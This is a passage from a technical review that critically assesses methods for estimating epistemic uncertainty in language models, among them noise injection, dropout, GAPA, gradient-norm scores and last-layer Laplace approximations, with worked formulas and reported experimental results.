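| Model | α, GSM8K | Gain | α, CSQA | Gain | α, TriviaQA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.05 | 5.75 | 0.09 | 2.74 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.09 | 6.17 | 0.09 | 2.11 | 0.07 | 1.09 |
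| Phi-3-mini | 0.05 | 6.65 | 0.07 | 1.55 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 2.65 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0.01 | 1.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.07 | 4.58 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.05 | 2.05 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 0.09 | 1.71 |

A model has one posterior over its weights, which doesn't depend on the dataset used to test it. Yet the noise meant to represent Mistral-7B's posterior is seven times as wide for CSQA as for TriviaQA. These values make sense as settings for an error detector, but they can't all describe the uncertainty that remains after training. Liu and colleagues also tried a single setting for all three datasets with Llama-3.2-3B, scaling the noise to the size of the activations. This kept part of the gain on GSM8K (0.799, compared with 0.827 for separately tuned noise) and nearly all of it on TriviaQA.

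A fixed setting also means that the experimenter decides how much epistemic uncertainty the model appears to have. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) estimates epistemic uncertainty by randomly switching off activations, and confirms that the estimate rises with the fraction switched off. The paper treats this as desirable in such a measure, but the model's training data are the same at every setting, so its actual epistemic uncertainty can't have changed.

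### What the noise adds to error detection

Noise injection improves error detection. With Llama-2-7B-chat, AUROC rose from 0.7156 to 0.7614 on GSM8K and from 0.7403 to 0.7505 on TriviaQA. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed (23.64% without noise and 24.09% with it). The smallest gain was for Phi-3 on TriviaQA, from 0.8200 to 0.8202, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the high starting point.

Averaged over the six models, the gain was 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CSQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of the noise builds up over the many steps of a written calculation. That is plausible, but it fits sensitivity better than missing knowledge. The noise helps least on TriviaQA, where the model has to answer from memory and its errors are therefore the most likely to come from facts it never learned.

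The gain on TriviaQA looks smaller beside two other results. Semantic entropy with noise reached an AUROC of 0.772 there, but length-normalised predictive entropy reached 0.793 without noise. And with Llama-3.2-3B, shuffling the worked examples in the prompt raised the AUROC from 0.774 to 0.783, almost as much as noise did (0.785). Liu and colleagues nevertheless classify the shuffling as aleatoric and the noise as epistemic.

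Which layers receive the noise also makes little difference. In one set of tests on CSQA, AUROC was 0.676 without noise and between 0.691 and 0.707 with noise in the lower, middle, upper or all layers, after the noise strength was adjusted. Gaussian noise did about as well as uniform noise with the same mean and variance. Liu and colleagues rightly take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that the results give no reason to prefer one of these supposed posteriors to another.

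### Does a correlation of 0.58 show two kinds of uncertainty?

Liu and colleagues also computed two entropies for each GSM8K question. They label the entropy from sampling at temperature 0.5 without noise mainly aleatoric, and the entropy from adding noise at temperature 0 mainly epistemic. The two had a Pearson correlation of 0.58, and the researchers concluded that the two measures capture complementary kinds of uncertainty.

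The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit GSM8K poorly because each problem has one right answer. None of the uncertainty about that answer is aleatoric, so the difference between the two scores can't be the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

The correlation would also be below 1 if both procedures measured exactly the same thing, because ten answers give only a rough estimate of entropy. If two independent batches of ten answers, produced in the same way, gave entropies with a correlation of 0.7, then 0.58 would be fairly close to the highest value we could expect. A first control would compute the sampling entropy twice, from separate batches, and compare the correlation between the two results with 0.58. The researchers drew 40 answers per question in their main experiments, which is enough for this.

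Other evidence suggests that noise adds something that temperature doesn't. On GSM8K, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1 without noise didn't improve AUROC further, but adding noise at 0.8 did. So the gain probably doesn't come only from more randomness, though this result doesn't establish what the extra signal is.

Testing whether a score measures epistemic uncertainty would require questions where the experimenter knows which kind of uncertainty is present. Some could be about random events whose probabilities the model knows, and others about invented facts, asked before and after training the model on them. An epistemic score should be low for the random events, high for the invented facts before training, and low for them afterwards. Adding noise at temperature 0 would fail this test on the coin from the earlier example, because the score would be high.

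### Noise as a source of variety

Noise can be useful without representing a posterior. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Many Minds from One Model*, introduce B-Trans, which adds a random Gaussian offset after each normalization layer, a layer that rescales the activations. The offset stays fixed throughout an answer, as in noise injection, and has the same variance in every direction, which the experimenter sets. The method is therefore very close to Liu and colleagues', but Yang and Zhang aim for variety and state that they are not attempting exact Bayesian inference. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines, B-Trans did about as well as ordinary sampling with one attempt, but was more likely than ordinary sampling to produce at least one correct answer when given more attempts. This shows that the altered models remain competent and differ in useful ways, but not whether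 they disagree more when the original model lacks knowledge.

Gan and Isola make the stronger claim in *Neural Thickets* (2026) that large, well-trained models have many specialists nearby in weight space, each better than the original at some task. Their method randomly changes the weights, keeps the changed models that perform best and combines their answers by vote. If they are right, small random noise reaches meaningfully different models, which would strengthen the case for noise injection.

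Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains but found that getting them didn't require any change inside the network. They added a fixed random bias to the frozen model's logits, which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely at every step. On the math problems in MATH-500, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to all the weights, with the same search budget, raised it to 74.7%. Across 28 combinations of model and task, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22. The largest models they tested had 7 billion weights, and they don't rule out useful structure nearby in weight space.

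Their result suggests testing noise injection against random biases on the logits, matched for strength. If the biases detected errors equally well, the improvement would not depend on sampling models with different knowledge. Liu and colleagues prefer hidden activations to logits because activations carry more abstract meaning, but their ablations move the noise only to attention and other layers, not to the logits. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that noise produces ordinary alternative models. It found that eight open models could identify which of two sentences had disturbed activations, often with perfect accuracy.

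### Dropout and masked attention

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, has a better-developed Bayesian justification. People mainly use it during training to stop a network from relying too heavily on particular neurons. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training with dropout can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. Users can then leave dropout on after training and treat each random mask as a draw from an approximate posterior.

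The argument requires a model trained with dropout, and many language models, including the Llama family, were trained without it. When Liu and colleagues dropped 1% of the outputs of the upper MLP layers, accuracy on CSQA fell from 70.11% to 67.50%. With additive noise instead, accuracy was 70.83%.

Even for models trained with dropout, the width of the distribution can be wrong. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because the dropout rate doesn't depend on the data. In the linear formula above, duplicating the data would double XᵀX and narrow the posterior. They admit that the example is somewhat contrived, but it shows that the dropout distribution doesn't necessarily narrow with more data. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) addresses the problem by learning the rate during training, so that the uncertainty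 can adapt as more data arrive. A noise level fixed after training isn't tied to the data in this way.

*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) uses dropout to adjust attention in classifiers based on BERT, an older kind of language model that labels text instead of generating it. The method makes several passes with dropout rates of 0.1 for the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for the MLPs. It measures how much each token's embedding varies between passes, which the paper calls epistemic uncertainty, and reduces the attention scores that involve highly variable tokens.

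This variation has little to do with ignorance if dropout acts directly on the embedding. With the usual rescaling, dropout turns an entry z into z/0.9 with probability 0.9 and into 0 otherwise, so the entry's standard deviation is |z|/3. The token's "uncertainty" is then a third of the average absolute value of its embedding's entries. Hossain and colleagues recognise the risk of this artefact and call the quantity a proxy. The method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.107 to 0.096, but temperature scaling, which only adjusts the final probabilities, achieved a smaller gap on data like the training data.

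*Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies random masks to generative models. Attention consists of parallel units called heads, which can each carry different information from earlier text. The method generates one answer, then evaluates it again under 40 random masks, each disabling about 15% of the heads in one layer. It computes the mutual information between the mask and each token, and reduces this score when the masked models favour tokens with similar meanings.

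They also ran a control that was not run for the 0.58 correlation. Using held-out data, they predicted their score from the model's answer probability and entropy, then tested whether the remainder, the part of the score this prediction missed, still separated wrong answers from right ones. When the prompt contained the text needed to answer, it did in five of six combinations of model and dataset, though weakly, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.60. On TriviaQA without supporting text, the remainder's AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing. On one of the datasets with supporting text, the mutual information for individual tokens had a correlation of about 0.9 with entropy. The size of a correlation, whether 0.9 or 0.58, therefore doesn't settle whether a score adds useful information.

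The extra information helped on BabiQA, which asks about short stories in the prompt. Among one model's more confident answers, 16.0% were wrong. Discarding the half with the highest masking scores reduced the error rate to 5.6%, while discarding the half with the highest entropy reduced it to 9.2%. On TriviaQA, entropy did slightly better than masking scores.

The researchers had predicted this pattern. Attention heads move information from the prompt to the answer, while the MLPs store much of what a model remembers. Masking heads therefore tests whether an answer depends on a few easily disrupted connections to the prompt. Such dependence is a failure to use available information, which more training on facts may not fix. Kim and colleagues "claim no empirical separation" of epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

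### Computing sensitivity directly

If small noise measures sensitivity, random sampling is unnecessary, because one can calculate the slopes. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, do this for all of a model's weights. Let g be the gradient of an answer's probability, meaning the list of its slopes with respect to the weights. The same linear approximation as before gives

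Var p ≈ gᵀ Cov(θ) g

where Cov(θ) is the covariance of the weights under the posterior. Since that covariance is unknown, they assume that every weight has the same variance and that no two weights are correlated. The estimate then becomes ‖g‖², up to a constant, and a single backward pass through the network produces it. For an answer longer than one token, they use the average token probability.

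This paper chooses α informally but argues at length for equal variances. One argument is that large networks have many directions in weight space that the training data hardly constrain. In those directions, the posterior stays close to the prior, and ordinary training methods correspond to a prior with equal variances. Equal variances may therefore approximate most of the covariance matrix well, but they ignore how the data narrowed the posterior in the remaining directions.

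On small problems, the researchers could compare their estimate with simulations of the full posterior. In classification, the rank correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. In a separate test with networks of increasing size, the correlation dipped at intermediate sizes and recovered to 0.87 at about a million weights. On a nonlinear regression problem it was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for a Laplace approximation, which estimates the covariance from the curvature of the training loss. So sensitivity can rank inputs much as a real posterior does. But these comparisons can't show whether the score would shrink by the right amount if the model were trained on more data, because they hold the training set fixed and the unknown constant cancels out of a correlation.

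The results for language models were much weaker. Averaged over four models, the gradient-based epistemic score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.52 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on TruthfulQA. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.55. Adding an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty to the epistemic score raised its AUROCs to 0.61 and 0.63, and the second was the best result on TruthfulQA. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that factual errors need not coincide with disagreement among plausible weights. They also say the score remains useful for ranking inputs "as a measure of local sensitivity to parameter perturbations", even where the Bayesian interpretation is only approximate.

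The unknown constant also prevents comparisons between models. A classifier trained to predict errors from the scores of three models did no better than chance on the fourth.

Their other argument for equal variances is that the original training data are usually unavailable, so the covariance would have to be estimated from other text. They tested this with a small classifier of newsgroup posts, for which they had all the training data and could compute a reference estimate. Covariances estimated from a single subject area made the model look too certain about that area. Equal variances ranked the posts more accurately, with a rank correlation to the reference of 0.979, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for the single-subject estimates. But covariances estimated from a representative sample of all the subject areas distorted the differences between areas less than equal variances did.

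## What do variances computed from a dataset measure?

With a fixed noise level, the experimenter decides how much the activations vary. An alternative is to run many texts through the frozen model, measure each activation's variance across them, and add noise with the same variance. Each neuron then gets noise on its own scale, and nobody has to pick a constant. But activations vary across a dataset for a different reason than they vary across a posterior.

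### One neuron, two questions

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for a question about coins and 5 for a question about Swahili. Across the two questions, its mean is 3 and its variance is 4. The law of total variance splits the variance of an activation a into two parts:

Var(a) = average over inputs of Var(a | x) + variance over inputs of mean(a | x)

The average term is the variation that remains when the input x is fixed. A frozen network computes one value for each input, so this term is 0, and the whole variance of 4 comes from the difference between the questions. Sampling several answers can change the activations for later tokens, but only by changing the text in the network's input, so the term is still 0.

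Wang and colleagues apply the same law to a language model's activations, but condition on the weights instead of the input. The epistemic part is the variance of the expected activation as the weights vary over the posterior. If the weights are frozen, this part is 0, however much the activations vary across a dataset.

Noise with a standard deviation of 2 would match the dataset's variance. It would spread the activation by the same amount around 1 for the coin question and around 5 for the Swahili question, however well the model knows either topic. As with fixed-size noise, one question could score higher only if the rest of the network were more sensitive to the noise on that question.

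Computing the variance from more text would not reduce it. If half of a million questions give 1 and the other half give 5, the variance is still 4. More data would instead reduce the uncertainty about the neuron's mean activation, whose standard error would be 2/√1,000,000 = 0.002. Learning can even increase the variance between inputs. An untrained neuron might give 3 for both questions, then 1 and 5 once the network learns to tell the two subjects apart, which would raise the variance from 0 to 4.

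Dataset variances are still useful for choosing how much noise to add to each neuron. Another neuron might have activations of 0.01 and 0.05 for the two questions. The noise that Liu and colleagues used in their main case study has a standard deviation of about 0.02, which equals this neuron's standard deviation across the questions but is only 1% of the first neuron's. Scaling the noise to each neuron's dataset variance would disturb both in proportion to how much they vary. This is a sensible way to design noise, but it doesn't measure what the model knows.

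### Noise from batches and from a single vector

Researchers gave dataset statistics a Bayesian interpretation before large language models were common. Batch normalisation is a training technique that rescales each activation using its mean and standard deviation over a batch, a randomly chosen group of training examples. *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks* (2018) argues that training this way is equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference. Its method, Monte Carlo batch normalisation, makes several predictions for the same input, each using the statistics of a different random batch, and treats their variation as model uncertainty.

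Here the noise comes from the training data, but its size depends on the batch size. The variance of the mean of B independent activations is the variance between inputs divided by B. For the neuron with a variance of 4, that is 0.125 with batches of 32 and about 0.002 with batches of 2,048. *On Batch Normalisation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2020) found that for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell almost to 0 at batch sizes of 1,024 and 2,048, while accuracy stayed about the same. The method uses the same batch size in training and testing, so each batch size required a separately trained network. But the networks were trained on the same images and were about equally accurate, so it's hard to see why the ones with large batches would have almost no epistemic uncertainty.

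Most current language models normalise within the activation vector of a single token, so they have no batch statistics to draw from. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) bases its noise scale on the spread within one such vector, measured by the median absolute deviation. For the vector (1, 2, 3, 4, 10), the median is 3, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 7, and the median of those distances is 1. The method multiplies this deviation by several other factors, including one computed from the model's output probabilities to represent its uncertainty. The scale changes with the input, but the deviation measures how much activations differ between neurons. The method adds noise to make further training more robust, so the noise doesn't need to represent a posterior.

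### A variance that grows with distance

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sophisticated method, Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), which gives unfamiliar inputs more variance than familiar ones. GAPA leaves the model's weights and point predictions unchanged, and adds to each activation a variance that depends on its distance from a stored set of activations.

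A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(z, z′) specifies how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. With the usual choice of kernel, the correlation is high for nearby points and close to zero for distant ones, so observing the function at one point reduces uncertainty mostly near that point.

GAPA runs a reference dataset through the frozen model and caches the pre-activations at a chosen layer. A pre-activation is the input to a neuron's activation function φ, a fixed curve such as tanh. GAPA then treats φ as if it were unknown and had been observed only at the cached points. Its best guess before any observation is φ itself, so every observation matches the guess exactly. The average prediction therefore remains φ everywhere, and the model gives the same answers as before.

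The variance at a new point z* is

σ²(z*) = k(z*, z*) − k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k*

where K contains the kernel values between cached points, k* contains those between z* and each cached point, and σₙ² is a small constant for numerical stability. The kernel is

k(z, z′) = c² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²))

With one cached point, no stabilising constant and c = ℓ = 1, the variance at distance d from the cached point is 1 − exp(−d²). This is 0 at the cached point, 0.632 at distance 1 and 0.982 at distance 2.

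Bergna and colleagues set the constants from the reference data. The length scale ℓ is the median distance between pairs of points, and all neurons in the layer share it. The amplitude c is the standard deviation of the neuron's pre-activations across the dataset. The variance therefore approaches c² far from the cache, and c² is the variance of the neuron's pre-activations between inputs. The neuron with pre-activations of 1 and 5 would have a maximum variance of 4.

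If we ignore the stabilising constant, the formula therefore simplifies to

σ²(z*) = c² r(z*)

where r(z*) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how close z* is to the cached points. Since the neurons share both the distances and the length scale, r is the same for all of them. So GAPA takes the variances between inputs from the previous example and multiplies the whole layer's by one measure of distance from the reference data.

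Because using millions of cached points directly would be too slow, GAPA groups them into clusters, keeps only the cluster centres, and uses the 50 centres nearest to each new point. The researchers prove that using only some of the centres can never give a lower variance than using all of them, and they call this conservative. The guarantee doesn't cover the clustering, which can lower the variance by placing a centre where the model has never produced an activation. Suppose the cache contains points at −1 and 1, and clustering replaces them with their average, 0. With c = ℓ = 1, the variance at 0 is about 0.352 given the original points, but 0 given their centre.

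GAPA then carries the variances to the output in the same pass that computes the prediction. At a linear layer, it multiplies each variance by the square of the corresponding weight and adds the results. At an activation function, it multiplies each variance by the square of the function's slope. In attention, GAPA assumes no uncertainty about which earlier tokens to use and carries only the variance of the information taken from them. The researchers also derived a version that includes uncertainty about which tokens to use, but found that its variances could grow quickly over many layers.

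### What is the variance about?

Nobody is uncertain about φ, because the computer can evaluate it exactly at any point and does so each time it runs the model. In the example, the Gaussian process gives a variance of 0.982 at distance 2 from the cached point, yet its error there as a prediction of φ is 0. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on GAPA, calls the neuron's true activation its "label". But these labels contain no information that the frozen network lacked, and the variance formula doesn't use them. Replacing all the later layers with random weights would also leave the variance at the chosen layer unchanged.

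A defender of GAPA can reply that the variance of a Gaussian process normally doesn't depend on the labels. In ordinary regression with fixed kernel constants, it depends on where the observations are, not on the observed values. Likewise, the posterior covariance in linear regression depends only on the training inputs. That covariance is still a good example of epistemic uncertainty, so ignoring the labels is not enough to disqualify GAPA.

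The linear-regression covariance counts as epistemic because it describes an unknown function that the model is trained to approximate. The prior expresses the model's assumptions about this function, and the inputs are its training examples. In GAPA, by contrast, the kernel describes a known function, and its constants come from activation statistics. The data come from the model's own training set only if the user caches that set or a representative part of it.

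GAPA's variances are better interpreted as a proxy for disagreement among plausible models. Training fits the later layers to the activations they receive from the training data. Far from those activations, the data constrain the later layers less, so networks that fit the data equally well may behave differently there. Distance from the cache could therefore predict disagreement among these networks, even though it isn't derived from them. One could test this hypothesis by comparing GAPA's variances with an ensemble's disagreement on the same inputs, much as Grünefeld and colleagues compared their gradient score with simulated posteriors.

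In the experiments on small networks, which test the idea less directly, Bergna and colleagues could cache activations from the actual training data. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the mutual information from GAPA separated digits from images of clothing with an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.962 for an ensemble. A detector can beat an ensemble at this task without approximating the disagreement among its members, so the result is weak evidence about whether GAPA measures epistemic uncertainty. On ordinary digits, the added variance slightly worsened the predicted probabilities, raising the average loss from 0.068 to 0.073 and the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.005 to 0.016.

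GAPA also had the lowest loss on three regression datasets. But for regression, the researchers also trained a small network to predict the noise in the answers, so the improvement doesn't come from the distance-based variance alone.

The earlier paper gives a better idea of how much the activation statistics contribute. Bergna and colleagues tested one version that took the kernel from these statistics and learned only two numbers, to rescale the final variance, and another that learned the kernel by predicting the correct answers. On a dataset of taxi journeys, the loss was 3.763 for the original network, 3.668 with the kernel from statistics and 3.268 with the learned kernel. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting the variances to the network's errors.

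The size of the cache also matters. In an ablation on the digits, the same network with the same training data had a loss of 0.248 with 10 cached points and 0.117 with 55,000. When the cache is drawn from the training data, its natural limit is the full training set. But for a language model trained on trillions of tokens, the user has to choose which texts to cache and how many points to keep.

### The test on Llama

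Bergna and colleagues applied GAPA to Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, using WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the reference dataset. They ran 96-token sequences from its training set through the model and cached about 12 million pre-activations for each layer they studied, then reduced them to as many as 100,000 cluster centres.

The task was to distinguish new WikiText-103 sequences from OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. The researchers removed special tokens and unusual spacing around punctuation, which would have made the source easy to recognise. At each token, GAPA gave a mean and a variance for the logits of the 512 most probable next tokens. The researchers drew 512 random samples of these logits, converted each into probabilities, and computed the mutual information. A sequence's score was the average mutual information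 over all its positions. They repeated the test five times, with 512 sequences each time.

They compared GAPA with a "temperature oracle", which divides all the logits by one temperature and uses the entropy of the resulting probabilities as its score. They chose the temperature that gave the highest AUROC on the test data, which they acknowledge is an unfair advantage, so the oracle shows the best result that rescaling the logits in this way can achieve. With about 1,000 or more cluster centres, GAPA's epistemic score beat the oracle's. A Laplace approximation of the last layer did no better than chance.

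GAPA worked better with 50 nearby centres than with fewer, and better with clusters than with randomly selected cached points. It generally did better in later layers, though its performance dropped markedly in the middle of the network.

The experiment shows that Llama's activations contain information about the source of a text that no single temperature can extract from its output. It doesn't show that Llama has more epistemic uncertainty about the web pages. The researchers say that OpenWebText is probably not out-of-distribution for Llama, only "OOD relative to the employed method". The text is unlike the data in the cache, but Llama may well have been trained on plenty of similar text.

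A simple control would swap the datasets by caching OpenWebText and testing whether Wikipedia articles then get higher scores. If they did, the same frozen model would appear more uncertain about web pages in one experiment and about Wikipedia in the other. But its epistemic uncertainty would not have changed, because its weights and training data would be the same in both. GAPA's formula gives strong reason to expect this reversal, at least in the variances it adds to the activations.

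The final score also depends on how confident the model is. For a choice between two answers, when the log-odds have a small variance v, the mutual information is approximately

I ≈ p(1 − p)v / 2

where p is the model's probability for one of the answers. With the same v, a prediction of 50% therefore gets about 25 times the score of a prediction of 99%. A question about a fair coin gets a positive epistemic score as soon as its wording is far enough from the cache to affect the logits, while a confident wrong answer hardly registers, as with injected noise. The Llama test could not reveal this problem, because it asked where texts came from and never checked whether the model's predictions were right.

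### Carrying variances from a trained posterior

The same rules can carry variances through a network wherever the variances came from, but the meaning of the output variance depends on their source. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) uses such rules for uncertain inputs, for noise injected during training, and for statistics of how activations vary over a whole training dataset.

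The rule for a single weight shows where GAPA differs from a Bayesian method. Let the weight have mean m and variance s, and let the activation it multiplies have mean u and variance v. If the two are independent, the variance of their product is

m²v + su² + sv

In a Bayesian network, each weight has a variance s, which comes from training. If a weight has mean m = 2 and s = 0.01, and the activation it multiplies is known to be exactly u = 5, the product has a variance of u²s = 0.25. GAPA keeps the weights fixed, so s = 0 and the product's variance is m²v, where v is the activation's variance. With m = 2 and a maximum v of 4, that variance ranges from 0 at a cached point to nearly 16 far from the cached points. More training data on a topic should reduce s for the weights that the topic depends on, but it would reduce v only if someone added similar text to the cache.

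In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) start from posteriors learned in this way, using an optimiser called IVON. IVON learns a mean and a variance for each weight and takes about as much compute as ordinary training. They then compare predictions made by using only the mean weights, by averaging over several sampled sets of weights, and by carrying the variances through the network in one pass.

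Their main measure is the largest share of questions a model can answer while getting at most 0.5% of those answers wrong. The table gives this share on three tests that combine images with text. The "linearised" column shows results for the method in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2024), which handles activation functions and attention much as GAPA does. The "CVP" column shows results for the new method.

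| Model and test | Mean weights only | Four samples | Linearised | CVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3, NLVR2 | 8.5% | 14.0% | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| BEiT-3, VQAv2 | 13.8% | 15.6% | 13.8% | 17.3% |
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 2.4% | 10.5% | 2.6% | 10.8% |

The linearised method does no better here than ignoring the variances. It replaces each curved function with a straight line around the mean, so the means inside the network are the same as they would be if the weights had no variance. CVP instead averages over the curve, which lets the variance at one layer change the mean at the next. The standard errors on NLVR2 are more than two percentage points, but CVP also did better than the linearised method on average across six tests (19.1% compared with 15.4%).

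These results matter for GAPA because it uses the same straight-line approximation, and its paper presents unchanged predictions as an advantage. They don't carry over directly, since GAPA ranks inputs by mutual information and its variances come from a different source. But they show that even variances learned in training can fail to improve decisions about when to answer if they are propagated too crudely.

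Neither the source of the variances nor the way they are propagated always has the larger effect on accuracy. Wieczorek and colleagues kept the posterior the same within each comparison, so their results can't show which matters more. Li and colleagues used the same propagation method with two kinds of posterior, a variational one learned during training and a Laplace approximation fitted afterwards. The Laplace version had the lower loss on eight of 11 regression datasets, and the largest difference in loss between the two versions was 1.74. Replacing sampling with their propagation method changed the loss by less than 0.2 on every dataset with the variational posterior, but by as much as 2.35 with the Laplace posterior. The two versions also came from different training runs, which may account for some of the differences.

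The source of a variance determines what it measures. If the variances describe differences between inputs, a more accurate rule for propagating them will better estimate how those differences affect the output, but the result still won't measure uncertainty about the weights.

There is also little evidence on how well the Bayesian methods work for language tasks. Li and colleagues tested a Laplace approximation on GPT-2, a small older language model, using three tasks that each have two possible answers. Their method's average losses were 0.665, 0.694 and 0.706. Assigning 50% to both answers every time would give a loss of 0.693. A method that linearises the whole network at once did better on two of the three tasks and about equally well on the other. CVP's tests covered image classification and questions about images, but not text generation.

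Unlike GAPA, a learned posterior requires someone to train or fine-tune the model with a suitable optimiser. The user also still partly chooses the posterior's overall width, as with injected noise. In IVON, a setting called the effective sample size controls how narrow the posterior is. Wieczorek and colleagues, who tuned their settings for good decisions about when to answer, used 500,000 for BEiT-3 on VQAv2 and 100 million for the same kind of model on NLVR2. But the training data still determine which weights have more variance than others, and neither a fixed noise level nor a cache of Wikipedia articles provides that information.

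## What is lost when only the last layer or a small adapter is perturbed?

The Laplace approximation uses the data to set the width of a posterior, and it can be applied to a model that has already been trained. Applying it to every weight of a large language model would take too much computation, so researchers restrict it to the last layer or to a small set of weights added in fine-tuning. All the other weights stay fixed, so the posterior includes no uncertainty about them.

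### A Gaussian around the trained weights

The approximation treats the trained weights as the peak of the posterior. As *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) explains, this assumes training with a penalty on large weights, which acts as a Gaussian prior. Near the peak, the log of the posterior falls off roughly like a parabola. For one weight w with trained value ŵ,

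log p(w | data) ≈ constant − (h/2)(w − ŵ)²

where h is the curvature of the total training loss, including the penalty. This is the log of a Gaussian with mean ŵ and variance 1/h. A weight with a curvature of 100 gets a standard deviation of 0.1. A weight with a curvature of 1 gets a standard deviation of 1, because moving it barely raises the loss.

With many weights, h becomes a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, and its inverse is the covariance. For 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries.

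Each training example adds curvature, so the Gaussian narrows as data accumulate. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) connects the approximation to a formula in which mutual information is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

### An unfamiliar input with familiar features

The last layer of a language model is linear. It multiplies a feature vector φ, which the lower layers compute, by a matrix of weights to produce the logits. In linear regression with a noise variance of 1, the variance of the prediction would be

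φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ

Each row of Φ contains the features of one reference input, ideally a training example, and λ is the prior precision (1 divided by the prior variance of each weight).

Suppose 100 reference inputs all have features (1, 0), and λ = 1. The matrix in brackets then has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. A new input with features (1, 0) has variance 1/101 ≈ 0.0099, and one with features (0, 1) has variance 1. Adding reference inputs at (0, 1) would reduce the second variance, as in the earlier regression example.

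The variance of 1 at (0, 1) is 1/λ, so it comes entirely from the prior. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) notes that people often tune the prior variance after training. Raising it lowers the model's confidence far from the data, up to a limit.

Now suppose the 100 reference inputs are questions about Spanish words, and the lower layers never learned to distinguish Swahili from Spanish. They map the question about *kichwa* to (1, 0) as well, so it also gets a variance of 0.0099. The formula can't account for any difference between inputs that the lower layers failed to distinguish. A posterior over the whole network could include models that separate the two languages, but a last-layer posterior can't. Gillis and Trappenberg list this as a basic limitation of last-layer methods.

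*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) compares a Bayesian treatment of all the layers, linearised around their current weights, with one of the last layer alone, and finds no regime in which restricting it to the last layer worsens the fit. It suggests that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features. However, the theory covers networks with random weights. Trained layers may discard distinctions between inputs that didn't help in training, whereas random layers tend to keep different inputs apart. The result therefore doesn't rule out the problem in the Swahili example.

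Bergna and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers gave mixed results. For a small network trained on pictures of clothing, a Laplace approximation over all the layers separated clothing from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.970, compared with 0.717 for the last layer alone. But for a 44-layer network trained on photographs, the last-layer version was better at detecting images of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.894 compared with 0.855. Covering more layers may not help if the approximation to their Hessian is poor.

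### Why the estimate collapsed on Llama

In classification, a reference input adds less curvature when the model is confident. With two possible answers, its contribution to ΦᵀΦ is multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for one of them. The next table repeats the example with this change.

| Model's confidence on the 100 reference inputs | Variance at (1, 0) | Variance at (0, 1) |
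|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.038 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.503 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 0.990 | 1 |

At 99.99% confidence, the familiar input gets almost the same variance as the unfamiliar one. A prediction that close to certainty hardly changes when the weights change, so it does little to constrain them.

An extreme case of this may explain why last-layer Laplace did no better than chance in Bergna and colleagues' Llama test, where they found that its estimated Fisher matrix was close to 0. The Fisher matrix measures how strongly the model's log-probabilities respond to changes in the weights, using the slope of each log-probability with respect to each weight. For a softmax classifier, it averages products of these slopes over the reference inputs and the possible answers, with each answer weighted by the probability the model gives it (*Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, 2025).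 For a linear last layer, it gives the curvature of the loss.

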